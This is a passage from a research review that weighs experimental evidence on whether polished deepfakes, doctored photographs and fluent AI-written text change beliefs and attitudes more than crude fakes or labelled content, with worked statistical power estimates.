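(The article prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but the differences and the overall average that it reports both imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

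The deepfake was significantly less credible than every other version. Weikmann and colleagues describe it as decent but not flawless, and think the imitator's voice may have revealed it as a fake. The cheapfake had the advantage of using von der Leyen's real voice, so it was arguably the closer likeness even though the technique was cruder. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice of tool than about polish.

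Hameleers reported the same ranking earlier, in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024). People rated political deepfakes as less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message, and neither kind of video was more credible than the same disinformation as text. The ranking is weak evidence, though. Participants in the two experiments saw cheapfakes and deepfakes "respectively", which implies that each experiment used one technique and that the researchers did not randomly assign people to a technique. Differences between the two samples or their videos could have produced the gap.

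In a newer experiment, reported in *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the disappearance of the airliner MH370. The claims appeared as text, with AI-generated still images, or with miscaptioned real videos. Only the real videos were more credible than text, and only for the Ukraine claims. Because the AI-generated images were stills, the experiment can't show whether a polished AI video would have been as credible as a real one. It does show that propagandists may not need AI to get realistic footage.

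### Polish and false beliefs

A fake that people find less credible can still leave them with a false belief. The clearest evidence comes from doctored photographs. *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* (Nash, 2018) reports two experiments that varied the quality of a fake while keeping its content almost identical.

In the first experiment, 174 British adults each saw one of three versions of a photograph of the 2011 wedding procession of Prince William and Kate Middleton. One was the genuine picture, with cheering crowds. In the other two, a graphic artist had added extra police and protesters with anti-monarchy placards. The artist carefully blended these figures into the polished version. In the crude version, some figures were the wrong size or colour, others were coarsely pixelated, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

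To check that the two fakes differed in quality, Nash showed 60 other people one picture each, told them it was doctored, and asked them to rate how convincing it was. The polished fake scored 4.55 out of 7, the crude one 2.55, and the genuine photograph 5.90.

The main participants were not told whether their picture was authentic. After it disappeared from the screen, they estimated how many of every 1,000 spectators had come to protest. The median estimate was 3 among those who saw the genuine photograph, 11 among those who saw the polished fake and 10 among those who saw the crude one. Both fakes had a significant effect, but the difference between them was not significant.

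Nash then repeated the experiment with an even cruder fake, in which some of the added figures had coloured edges, as if badly cut out. This widened the gap in convincingness to 5.90 against 2.10. The study also included questions about policing, to mislead participants who tried to guess its purpose. Nash excluded five people who seemed to have an idea of the real aim, which left 212.

This time, the median estimate was 10 protesters for the genuine photograph, 20 for the polished fake and 10 for the crude one. Although the medians for the crude fake and the genuine photograph were the same, estimates in the crude-fake group were higher overall, and the difference was statistically significant.

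A third experiment, with 203 people, used a label instead of poor workmanship. The artist added protesters and riot police to a picture of the 2012 Olympic torch relay, and some participants saw this fake with a prominent note that it had been "Photoshopped". The median estimate was 5 protesters per 1,000 for the genuine picture, 35 for the unlabelled fake and 10 for the labelled one. The label reduced the effect on beliefs but did not remove it, although 27 of 32 people in a separate check could repeat the gist of the label.

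Nash combined all three experiments and grouped the labelled fake with the two crude ones as "unbelievable". Compared with genuine photographs, believable fakes raised estimates of the number of protesters by 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.90), and unbelievable fakes raised them by 0.50 (0.30 to 0.70). The unbelievable fakes therefore had about 70% of the effect of the believable ones, perhaps because any picture of protesters makes unrest at the event feel familiar.

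The difference of 0.20 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.40) is the closest thing to a direct estimate of how much added realism changes belief. Nash is right that low credibility did not "reliably" reduce the effect, but polish could still have accounted for more than half of the polished fake's influence. The believable fake had the larger estimated effect in all three experiments. Only two of them varied workmanship, and their average difference, weighted by size, is about 0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.40.

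These experiments don't prove that everyone who gave a higher estimate of the number of protesters had recognised the picture as fake. One group rated how convincing the pictures were and another estimated the number of protesters, and Nash did not ask the second group whether they thought their picture was authentic. Some may have glanced at the crude fake without noticing the missing wheel. People often scroll through social media just as quickly, so the result may still be a good guide to what happens there.

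The videos of von der Leyen had a similar effect on belief, as the middle column of the table above shows. Compared with the genuine interview, both the cheapfake and the deepfake left people significantly more convinced that she favoured Christian refugees. Average belief was slightly higher for the cheapfake than for the deepfake, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The miscaptioned interview's effect did not differ significantly from that of any other version, even though it had the same false caption as the altered videos.

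The deepfake's low credibility therefore did not stop people from accepting its claim. However, the two fakes differed in wording as well as technique. In the cheapfake, von der Leyen said only that Christian refugees were welcome, which does not imply that others were unwelcome. In the deepfake, she expressed a preference. This more explicit statement may have made up for the less convincing voice, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from that of technique.

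The measure of belief is also weak. Weikmann and colleagues asked about four false statements, and only the one that closely matched the videos showed an effect. Some participants may have reported what they had just heard von der Leyen say without forming a lasting belief about her. The researchers put the question among several others near the end of the survey to reduce this risk.

The learning results from Wegmann and colleagues are consistent with this. Participants took a multiple-choice test before and after the lesson on viruses, and their scores improved by about the same amount whether the presenter was real or synthetic. People can evidently learn facts from a video they trust less. But these facts were true, the soundtrack conveyed all of them, and the test measured what people learned, which isn't always what they believe.

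An Irish experiment offers the best sign that polish helps. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. They then compared the videos with text and synthetic audio among 443 people. The fakes told damaging but plausible stories about the politicians Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald.

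Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of people falsely remembered the invented events when they were presented as text, 14% when they were presented as audio or as video made with free tools, and 25% when they were presented as a higher-quality deepfake made with a paid service. If quality was the only difference between the free and paid versions, better quality nearly doubled the share of people with false memories.

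The groups were probably too small to support that conclusion. Two stories in three formats make six groups, and the paid version adds at least one more. If the researchers divided the 443 people evenly, each group had at most about 63, of whom 25% is about 16 people and 14% is about 9. The 11-point gap would then have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 3 points in favour of the free tool to 25 points in favour of the paid one. Combining the free deepfakes of both politicians would narrow this range only slightly.

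A larger study at University College Cork, also led by Murphy, tested deepfakes about housing with more than 2,000 people. According to The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, 23% of those who saw a deepfake falsely remembered the story, compared with 22% of those who read it. Video's advantage over text in the smaller study almost disappeared in the larger one. The false-memory rate for text was also nearly four times as high as in the smaller study, which suggests that the choice of story can matter far more than the format. The larger study did not compare polished deepfakes with crude ones, so the smaller study's most interesting result has yet to be properly tested.

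### Attitudes, votes and sharing

A false belief about an event may leave people's opinions unchanged. None of Nash's fakes, polished or crude, had a clear effect on support for the royal wedding or on whether people said they would attend or protest at a similar event.

In the von der Leyen experiment, the deepfake was the only version that significantly worsened people's view of the politician. Its viewers rated her integrity 0.52 points lower than those who saw the genuine interview, or about 0.3 standard deviations. The cheapfake group rated her 0.31 points lower, which was not significant. These results alone do not establish that only deepfakes harm reputations.

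Showing that the deepfake changed beliefs more requires comparing it directly with the crude fake, and Weikmann and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, with a gap of 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. One effect can just pass the threshold for significance and another just miss it even when they are almost the same size. The deepfake's wording was also more explicit, which could account for any real difference. In Dan's experiment on invented scandals, crude edits and deepfakes did similar damage to a fictitious politician.

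In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Weikmann and colleagues found that the deepfake hurt von der Leyen's image more among people with stronger anti-immigration views. These viewers may have disliked hearing her welcome refugees of any kind, so part of the harm may not have come from the false claim, which portrayed her as a bigot.

Plohl and colleagues measured attitudes to climate change and immigration before and after people watched the videos. The effect on attitudes did not depend on whether the videos were genuine, high-quality deepfakes or low-quality deepfakes. The high-quality deepfakes had no detectable advantage even though the low-quality ones had worse pictures and voices, less suitable sources and messages that did not fit the speaker, all of which should have made them less persuasive.

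This may be because most people have heard years of argument about immigration and climate change, so one more minute from a familiar public figure is unlikely to change their views much, however good the video looks. Polish might matter more when a claim is new to people, such as the promise falsely attributed to the finance minister.

Plohl and colleagues also found that attitudes moved further toward the video's message among people who considered its content trustworthy. They conclude that a deepfake's influence depends more on how viewers perceive it than on its objective quality. But the researchers could not randomly assign trust. Their measure of it included whether the information fitted what viewers already knew, so people who were open to the message would have scored higher from the start. The same sorting problem makes believers and doubters hard to compare.

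In the Irish studies, more realistic fakes didn't consistently have a larger effect on voting intentions either. Hedrih reports that the paid deepfake, the best video in the first study, reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23%, while the audio version reduced it by 31%. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions. Murphy and colleagues' abstract gives the reduction as "up to 20%", which doesn't match either of Hedrih's figures for Harris, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In the larger Cork study, The Journal reports that voting intention fell by 4% among people who saw a deepfake and by 13% among those who read the same story.

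Signs of approval from other people may help a crude fake more than better editing would. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025), from the University of Amsterdam, reports experiments with 874 and 733 people. Edited videos were no more credible than text or still images. When other users appeared to endorse the fakes, however, they could mislead people and damage the politicians they targeted. Such endorsements are easy to fake with a few extra accounts, though the experiments did not test whether they matter more than technical polish.

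Polish could also increase harm by making people more likely to share a fake, even if a polished fake changed each viewer's beliefs no more than a crude one. The evidence conflicts. Plohl and colleagues' separate analysis of their experiment, *How deepfake quality, media literacy, and personal attitudes shape detection*, found that participants liked the high-quality deepfakes more but were not significantly more willing to share them. Chua and Ahmed, in *Sensory Modalities and Deepfakes*, found that people were more willing to share video deepfakes than cheapfakes or audio deepfakes. Their comparison involved different techniques and media, so something other than quality may explain the difference. Both studies measured what people said they would share, not what they actually shared.

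### What a small experiment can miss

Many of these comparisons ended with "no significant difference". How much this proves depends on how large a difference the experiment could have detected.

Suppose a crude fake leaves 10% of viewers with a false belief and a polished version leaves 12%. If a million people saw the polished fake, it would mislead 20,000 more of them than the crude one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

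n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of false belief, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With rates of 10% and 12%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800.

The experiment would need about 7,600 people to compare just two versions of one fake. With 63 people in each group, roughly the size of the groups in the smaller Irish study, it would have only about a 6% chance of finding the difference. The crude fake would appear to do better nearly a third of the time. For groups this small to have an 80% chance of showing a difference, the polished fake would have to raise the rate from 10% to about 29%.

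Small experiments can also overestimate effects. With 63 people per group, the observed gap would have to be about 11 points to count as significant, more than five times the true gap of 2 points. If journals and newspapers prefer to report significant results, the published figures from small studies will tend to be too large. The 11-point gap between the free and paid deepfakes in Ireland may therefore be an overestimate, though better deepfakes may well produce more false memories.

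Comparing average ratings takes fewer people, but still more than most of these studies had. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of video's advantage over text for attitudes, a study needs nearly 1,600 people per group. Weikmann and colleagues had about 200 per group, as did Nash after combining three experiments. With groups of that size, the difference must be about 0.28 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

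Most of these experiments also used only one or two fakes of each kind, and recruiting more people would not fix that. A better experiment would take several dozen claims, make a crude and a polished version of each with identical wording, and randomly assign people to see one or the other. AI tools make this much cheaper than it was when Nash had to hire a graphic artist.

### How large the benefit of polish could be

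The experiments on photographs and on von der Leyen give a rough estimate of how much more a polished or more advanced fake changes beliefs and attitudes than a crude one. The table shows this difference in standard deviations, and it is negative where the crude fake had more effect. Nash's figures come from the article, while those for von der Leyen are converted from seven-point scales and adjusted for the number of comparisons the researchers made.

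| Experiment | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Estimated number of protesters | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.40 |
| Nash | Estimated number of arrests | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.09 |
| Nash | Estimated violence | 0.14 | −0.06 to 0.34 |
| Weikmann and colleagues | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | −0.12 | −0.38 to 0.14 |
| Weikmann and colleagues | Damage to her image | 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.38 |

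For misperceptions, the estimate for protesters deserves the most weight, because Nash chose that question in advance as the critical one and the artist put protesters in the picture, whereas people had to infer arrests and violence. An advantage of around 0.2 standard deviations is therefore a reasonable guess for polished photographs, although zero and 0.4 are both possible. The figure for von der Leyen is less useful for judging the effect of polish, because the deepfake was less convincing than the cheapfake. The polished photographs were far more convincing than the crude ones, but the difference in belief was much smaller. Either people who doubted the crude fakes must have changed their beliefs almost as much as those who accepted the polished ones, or many people never noticed the flaws.

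The evidence that polish affects credibility is stronger, if "polished" means free of noticeable flaws and not just made with AI. The loss of half a standard deviation that Wegmann and colleagues measured came from 2023 software, and better generators should remove most of it. The deepfakes in the Utah study of the housing measure were already about as hard to identify as genuine recordings. No experiment discussed here has compared such a near-perfect deepfake with a crude fake of the same claim and measured what people believed, so the effect of the latest improvements on belief is unknown.

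Polish has less room to increase a fake's effect on attitudes. The deepfake lowered ratings of von der Leyen by only 0.3 standard deviations compared with a genuine interview, and the cheapfake seems to have lowered them by more than half as much. The null results of Dan and of Plohl and colleagues also make a large benefit from polish unlikely. None of these experiments had the nearly 1,600 people per group needed to reliably detect a benefit of 0.1 standard deviations.

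## Why do fakes that people recognise still have effects?

Nash's badly doctored photographs had about 70% of the effect of the convincing ones. Perhaps many people missed the flaws. But a picture can also influence someone who knows it is fake, or who has no reason to treat it as proof. If that happens often, realism matters less, because a fake that influences people who recognise it gains little from fooling them.

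### Familiarity, imagery and credibility

According to the source monitoring framework, a theory of how people distinguish memories from things they imagined, memories don't record their source, so people have to judge it from clues. An event seems real if it comes to mind easily and in detail, and people demand less detail if they already think it probably happened. A fake can interfere with this judgement by making an event feel familiar, supplying details that help people imagine it, or serving as evidence that it happened. Only the last requires people to find the fake convincing.

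Nash, Wade and Brewer tried to separate the three in *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*. They filmed 60 students and staff at the University of Warwick copying 26 simple actions that a research assistant performed. Two days later, the participants watched clips of 12 actions. Two of these, such as saluting or clapping, were false: the participants had neither seen nor performed them in the first session. Each person saw one of three versions of the clips:

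- A split-screen forgery seemed to show the participant watching the assistant perform the action.
- The assistant performed it alone.
- A stranger performed it in a different room.

Participants then rated how sure they were that they had performed each action themselves. If familiarity was enough, all three versions should create false beliefs. If imagery mattered, the assistant should have more effect than the stranger, because her face and the room matched people's real memories. If credibility mattered, the forgery should have the most effect.

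All three versions made people more inclined to believe that they had performed actions they had not. Even the stranger's clip did so, though it was no evidence of what they had done. The assistant's clip had no more effect than the stranger's, so there was no sign that imagery helped. The forgery had the largest effect, exceeding each of the others by more than 1.2 standard deviations. Familiarity alone can therefore produce some false belief, but convincing evidence produced much more.

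Credibility may not explain all of that gap. People who saw the forgeries were also surer about actions they really had performed, which suggests the extra detail made everything in the clips more familiar. With only 20 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of imagery. Nash and colleagues describe an earlier study in which adults more often developed false memories of a childhood event if they had their old class photograph to help them. The photograph was genuine and didn't show the event, but it may have supplied details such as the teacher's face.

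People can also remember a picture but forget where its content came from. Henkel and Carbuto, cited by Nash and colleagues, found that photographs of actions caused more of these source errors than written descriptions did. But the information isn't always lost. When the Warwick team finally asked participants which two actions in the video they had not performed, 60% named both. Picking two of the 12 actions at random would succeed about once in 66 tries. Many said they were making educated guesses, but they evidently knew more about the source than they had used a few minutes earlier.

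### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make a claim feel true without providing any evidence for it. Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims about their own … pasts*. They gave 89 students in New Zealand the names of 40 obscure animals, such as the shoebill. The students pretended to give each animal food or take food away by moving a bean between a bag and a bowl.

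After a 30-second distraction, students saw the animals' names again and had to decide whether the statement "I gave food to this animal" was true. Half the names now came with a photograph of the animal. None of the photographs showed the animal eating, but they made students more likely to believe they had fed it.

In four further experiments, Cardwell and colleagues found that photographs also affected beliefs about other people's experiences, and had more effect when the animals were unfamiliar. They suggest that a picture helps related thoughts come to mind more easily, and people mistake this ease for a sign that something happened. They describe similar effects on general knowledge. For example, people more readily accept that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when the claim appears beside a photograph of the nuts.

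If this carries over to politics, an ordinary portrait of the finance minister, with no forgery, could make the text post about her promise more believable. But in these experiments the photographs increased belief only in positive claims, so the effect may not extend to smears. However, in an earlier study that Cardwell and colleagues review, people more often claimed to remember false news events when the headline came with a related photograph, and one of those headlines was an unflattering one about Tony Blair and a botched rescue in Baghdad. It is unclear whether photographs help smears as much as they help praise.

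### Repetition and time

Seeing a fake again makes its content more familiar, so repetition might make people believe it. *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) reports a Nanyang Technological University study of four deepfakes in eight countries. In one of the deepfakes, Kim Kardashian appeared to say that she manipulates people online for money. People who had seen a deepfake before rated its claim as more accurate. But the Kardashian video had already gone viral. If the researchers compared people who happened to have seen it with people who hadn't, the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much time they spent looking at accounts that post such videos.

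The damage from a fake could also grow over time, or at least outlast a viewer's doubts, because the viewer might remember the accusation against the minister for weeks but forget that it came from a fake. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer, Marina Tulin and Tom Dobber followed people for about a week to track the effects.

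*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some watched a genuine political address and others watched a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivering an extreme anti-immigrant monologue. Both fake speeches contradicted the politicians' views, and viewers in both countries found them far less believable than the genuine addresses.

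Even so, people thought worse of both politicians. Opinions fell most among their supporters, since opponents' opinions could hardly go lower. People's views on the issues didn't change in response. Americans didn't view the riot more favourably after Pelosi seemed to defend it, which makes sense because the video contained new information about Pelosi, not about the riot.

Seeing the deepfake twice hurt opinions of Pelosi more than seeing it once but did not make it more believable, so repetition can apparently increase dislike without increasing belief. Most of the damage in both countries had faded by the end of the week. This counts against the idea that fakes become more persuasive as people forget their source, at least over a few days and when people don't keep hearing the same accusation.

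### Did the doubters change their minds?

The title of Petrova's article implies that viewers who saw through the deepfakes still thought less of the politicians, but the averages alone don't establish that. Suppose that 30% of viewers believe the Pelosi video and rate her 10 points lower, while the other 70% recognise it as fake and don't change their ratings. Average believability would be low and her average rating would fall by 3 points, even though the video didn't affect anyone who recognised it as fake.

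The fact-checks in the same study are better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. According to Petrova, reading a correction immediately after the video made participants even less likely to think the footage was real but did not reverse the damage to the politician. If believing the video had caused the harm, reducing belief should have reduced the harm. In the notation used earlier, q fell and the average effect did not, which suggests that believers (a) and doubters (b) reacted about equally.

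Alternatively, the correction may have changed too few minds about the footage to produce a visible difference in ratings, or it may have done some damage by repeating the accusation. Its content could also matter, since Petrova describes the corrections as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Refuting what Pelosi supposedly said about the riot doesn't establish that she never said it, so someone could accept every point and still think worse of her for having made the speech.

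Negative material may also be unusually hard to discount. *Deepfake smiles matter less*, a study of psychological and neural responses to faces, found that smiles had less effect when people presumed that the faces were deepfakes, while angry faces got much the same response whether or not people presumed this. Reacting to an angry face is very different from forming an opinion of a politician, but if the same asymmetry applied to both, recognised fakes would work better as smears than as flattery.

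### Warnings on deepfake videos

Warning people before they watch a video tests the same question more directly, because they know from the start what they are watching. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute deepfake in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seemed to be caught on hidden camera in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. In the third, British participants watched a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat.

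Some participants got no warning, while others read beforehand that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, another group read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated how likely it was that the person was guilty and explained why. The table shows how many called the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
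|---|---|---|---|
| Confession inaudible | 12% | 10% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, no warning | Not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Deepfake, general warning | Not tested | 63% | Not tested |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Warned, and thought it was a deepfake | 54% | 45% | 50% |

(In the second experiment, the last row includes people who got only the general warning.)

About half of the people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it as evidence of guilt. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who accepted the warning did so, almost the same proportion as among those who didn't accept it (12 of 23).

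The warnings reduced the video's effect more than Clark and Lewandowsky emphasise. In the second experiment, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was −0.29 when his confession was inaudible, 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 after the deepfake with the specific warning. The specific warning therefore cut the video's effect by more than 60%, from 2.43 points to 0.91. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the share of the effect that remained could be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds.

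The general warning reduced the guilt rating almost as much, to 0.73, but did not make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. It may have made them more careful about judging anyone on a single clip. Most people who recognised the fake after a specific warning cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, as their reason, and fewer mentioned the warning. Unwarned viewers watched the same video but were close to undecided about whether it was fake. Here, too, people seem to have noticed the flaws mainly when something prompted them to look.

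Some people who accepted the warning may not have been sure that the confession was false. The researchers counted anyone who thought that the video was at least "maybe" a deepfake as accepting the warning, and a person can think both that a video may be fake and that the man in it may be guilty. Carter also existed only inside the experiment, and the video was nearly all that participants knew about him. Some may have judged him as they would a character in a film, whose crimes count within the story although an actor performed them. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though none of the written explanations showed confusion about what was fictional.

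*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run, which included comments by a fictional politician, Christian Whittaker, on how dangerous the road was. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman claimed to have seen him driving the car. Some were warned that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false. They rated Whittaker as less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but as much more guilty than people who had seen no video did.

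In the second experiment, a voiceover at the start of some versions introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The version with both a warning and the damaging introduction still had about half the effect of the version with neither. Based on the statistics that Spearing and colleagues report, the introductions changed ratings of guilt by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the warning. The introductions did not affect whether people thought the video was a deepfake. Viewers' opinion of the woman mattered at least as much as their opinion of the footage, even though she had never made the accusation.

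Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event. If viewers discard the accusation against Whittaker, they no longer know who drove the car, so they hold on to a bad answer rather than have none. If so, the deepfake was more likely to have an effect here because the briefing offered no other suspect. In real life, police or journalists might name one.

### When corrections work

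The strongest contrary evidence is Dan's experiment on fabricated scandals. When people who saw a fake video also read a journalistic fact-check, the damage to the politician shrank considerably and in some cases disappeared. That damage had extended to voting intentions, so the fact-check did more than correct a factual belief.

The idea of a gap helps to reconcile this with the hit-and-run experiments. People still have to explain who was driving in a crash, but they have nothing left to explain once they learn that a scandal never happened.

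It is harder to explain why fact-checks failed to help Pelosi and Buma, since a speech that never took place leaves no gap either. The wording of the corrections may be the reason. Or the videos may have reminded viewers of things they already disliked about the two politicians, who had long public records, and correcting a video doesn't address those. This second explanation fits poorly with the finding that supporters reacted most. An experiment that used the same correction for a known and an unknown politician would help show which explanation is right.

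### Images that nobody is meant to believe

All of these experiments treat a recognised fake as a failed deception, but often nobody was trying to deceive. Someone who dislikes the finance minister might post an AI image of her shovelling pensioners' savings into a banker's furnace without meaning anyone to believe it happened. Other people who dislike her can share it because it expresses what they already feel, much as they might share a cartoon.

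Many political deepfakes seem to be recognisable as fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes an analysis of a database of political deepfake incidents, especially those around the 2024 US presidential election. Most were not meant to mislead. Some were absurd satire, others promoted a cause or taught people about deepfakes, and many portrayed a candidate favourably. But the database includes only fakes that someone noticed, so it probably undercounts the most deceptive ones.

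Some creators have reasons to avoid realism. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that creators in India cared more about persuading people than deceiving them, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. An article from Transforming Society describes right-wing populist movements producing obviously fake images, which it calls "shallowfakes" to distinguish them from deepfakes.

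This evidence is about what people make, so it doesn't show whether plainly artificial images change anyone's opinion. The images may mostly please people who already agree with them. But labelling them "AI-generated" could have little effect on how widely they spread. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2025 experiment by Wittenberg and others in which such labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on whether people said they would engage with it. We would expect this result if people often share things for reasons other than believing them.

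### How much this leaves for realism

The more a fake still affects people who recognise it as fake, the less its maker gains by making it convincing. In the earlier example of the minister, 30% of viewers believed the crude fake and 60% believed the polished one. The table below gives the average effect of each fake as a percentage of its effect on someone who believes it. The first three rows roughly span the range of uncertainty in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment.

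| Effect on doubters, compared with believers | Crude fake | Polished fake | Increase from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 37% | 64% | 73% |
| One-third | 53% | 73% | 38% |
| Two-thirds | 77% | 87% | 13% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% | None |

This is only a rough guide, because some people who read the warning still thought the video was real, and some who didn't read it had doubts. But it shows how much depends on how strongly doubters react compared with believers, which nobody has measured well. If the fact-checks failed Pelosi and Buma because doubters reacted as strongly as believers, a more polished fake would have done almost no extra damage. Dan's fact-checks suggest the opposite. Little or no harm remained once people knew that the scandal was false, so the harm depended heavily on people believing it.

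But in Dan's experiment, the crude edits did as much damage as the deepfakes. The most likely reason is that people who had not read a fact-check believed both. Even when a fake works only if people believe it, more realism doesn't increase its effect if a crude version already convinces viewers who have no reason to doubt it.

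## Does more fluent or more human-seeming AI text persuade more?

Text has no face or voice that could seem fake, so realism means something different for text than for video. Suppose someone wants to turn voters against the finance minister with articles and messages instead of a clip. A better AI system might help by writing fluent prose where a foreign propagandist would make mistakes, by passing as a worried pensioner in an online conversation, or by arguing better, with more facts and quicker answers to objections. Fluency and seeming human are kinds of realism, but arguing well is not, because a strong argument can persuade people who know that a machine wrote it.

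Most of the evidence suggests that AI text persuades more through its arguments than by being fluent or seeming human. AI text has been fluent enough to persuade for years, and telling people that a human wrote a message usually does little to make it more persuasive. Filling a conversation with factual claims has a much larger effect, and chatbots that do this change opinions more than human experts do. But nearly all of these results come from conversations that researchers paid people to have.

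### Fluent prose

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the first good comparison of AI text with real propaganda. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, including one claiming that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. For each topic, they gave GPT-3, an early large language model, a sentence or two with the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate, and had it write three new articles.

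In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims on all six. Their answers on the four topics they hadn't read about served as the baseline.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
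| GPT-3, with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

Readers thought GPT-3's articles were at least as well written and trustworthy as the originals, but the articles were slightly less persuasive. Their main weakness was that some failed to make the claim. After a researcher discarded two of the 18 articles for this reason, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant.

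Editing the prompts also made the articles more persuasive, but it isn't clear why. The researchers corrected the English in the example articles and replaced the extract from the original with a plain statement of the claim. The new articles may have persuaded more people because they read better or because they were more direct.

The last row probably overstates how well GPT-3 did. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, and even three equally good articles would get different scores by chance. If about 400 people read each one, the highest of the three scores would be about 2 points too high on average.

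Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a real operation, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began using GPT-3 in September 2023. Their study, *Generative Propaganda* (not the Indian research of the same title described earlier), showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the change. Both sets increased agreement with their claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. The site had previously copied most of its articles from other outlets, so its prose was already fluent. The larger change was in daily output, which rose to 2.4 times its earlier level.

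Readers rated GPT-3's prose as highly as that of working propagandists, so the greater fluency of today's models can add little to their persuasiveness. It could still matter where people treat mistakes as a warning sign, as with phishing emails, or where the text would otherwise be written by someone who barely knows the language.

### Passing as human

People have had trouble recognising AI text for years. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. To find out how much believing that a human wrote a text affects its persuasiveness, researchers can show everyone the same text and randomly vary who they say wrote it.

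Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether labelling a message as AI-written changes how much it persuades. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, support for the policies rose by 9.7 points out of 100. The gain was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, and almost the same with the AI label as with none. Neither difference was statistically significant, although about nine in ten people believed the label they saw.

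Passing as human might still make AI text modestly more persuasive. The margin of error ran from the AI label reducing persuasion by 2.9 points to increasing it by 0.8, so the human label could have accounted for up to about 30% of the message's effect. The AI label also described the model as an expert, and a label without that description might have reduced persuasion more.

An earlier experiment, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), found a clearer penalty for AI labels. People rated arguments with the label as less persuasive, but the ratings didn't measure whether the arguments changed people's attitudes.

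The apparent author might matter more in a conversation, but the results conflict. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Neither describing the chatbot as an "expert" instead of an AI nor giving it a more human tone made a significant difference to how much their beliefs changed. However, an "expert" need not be a person, and only 45% of the people given this description clearly referred to their partner as human afterwards.

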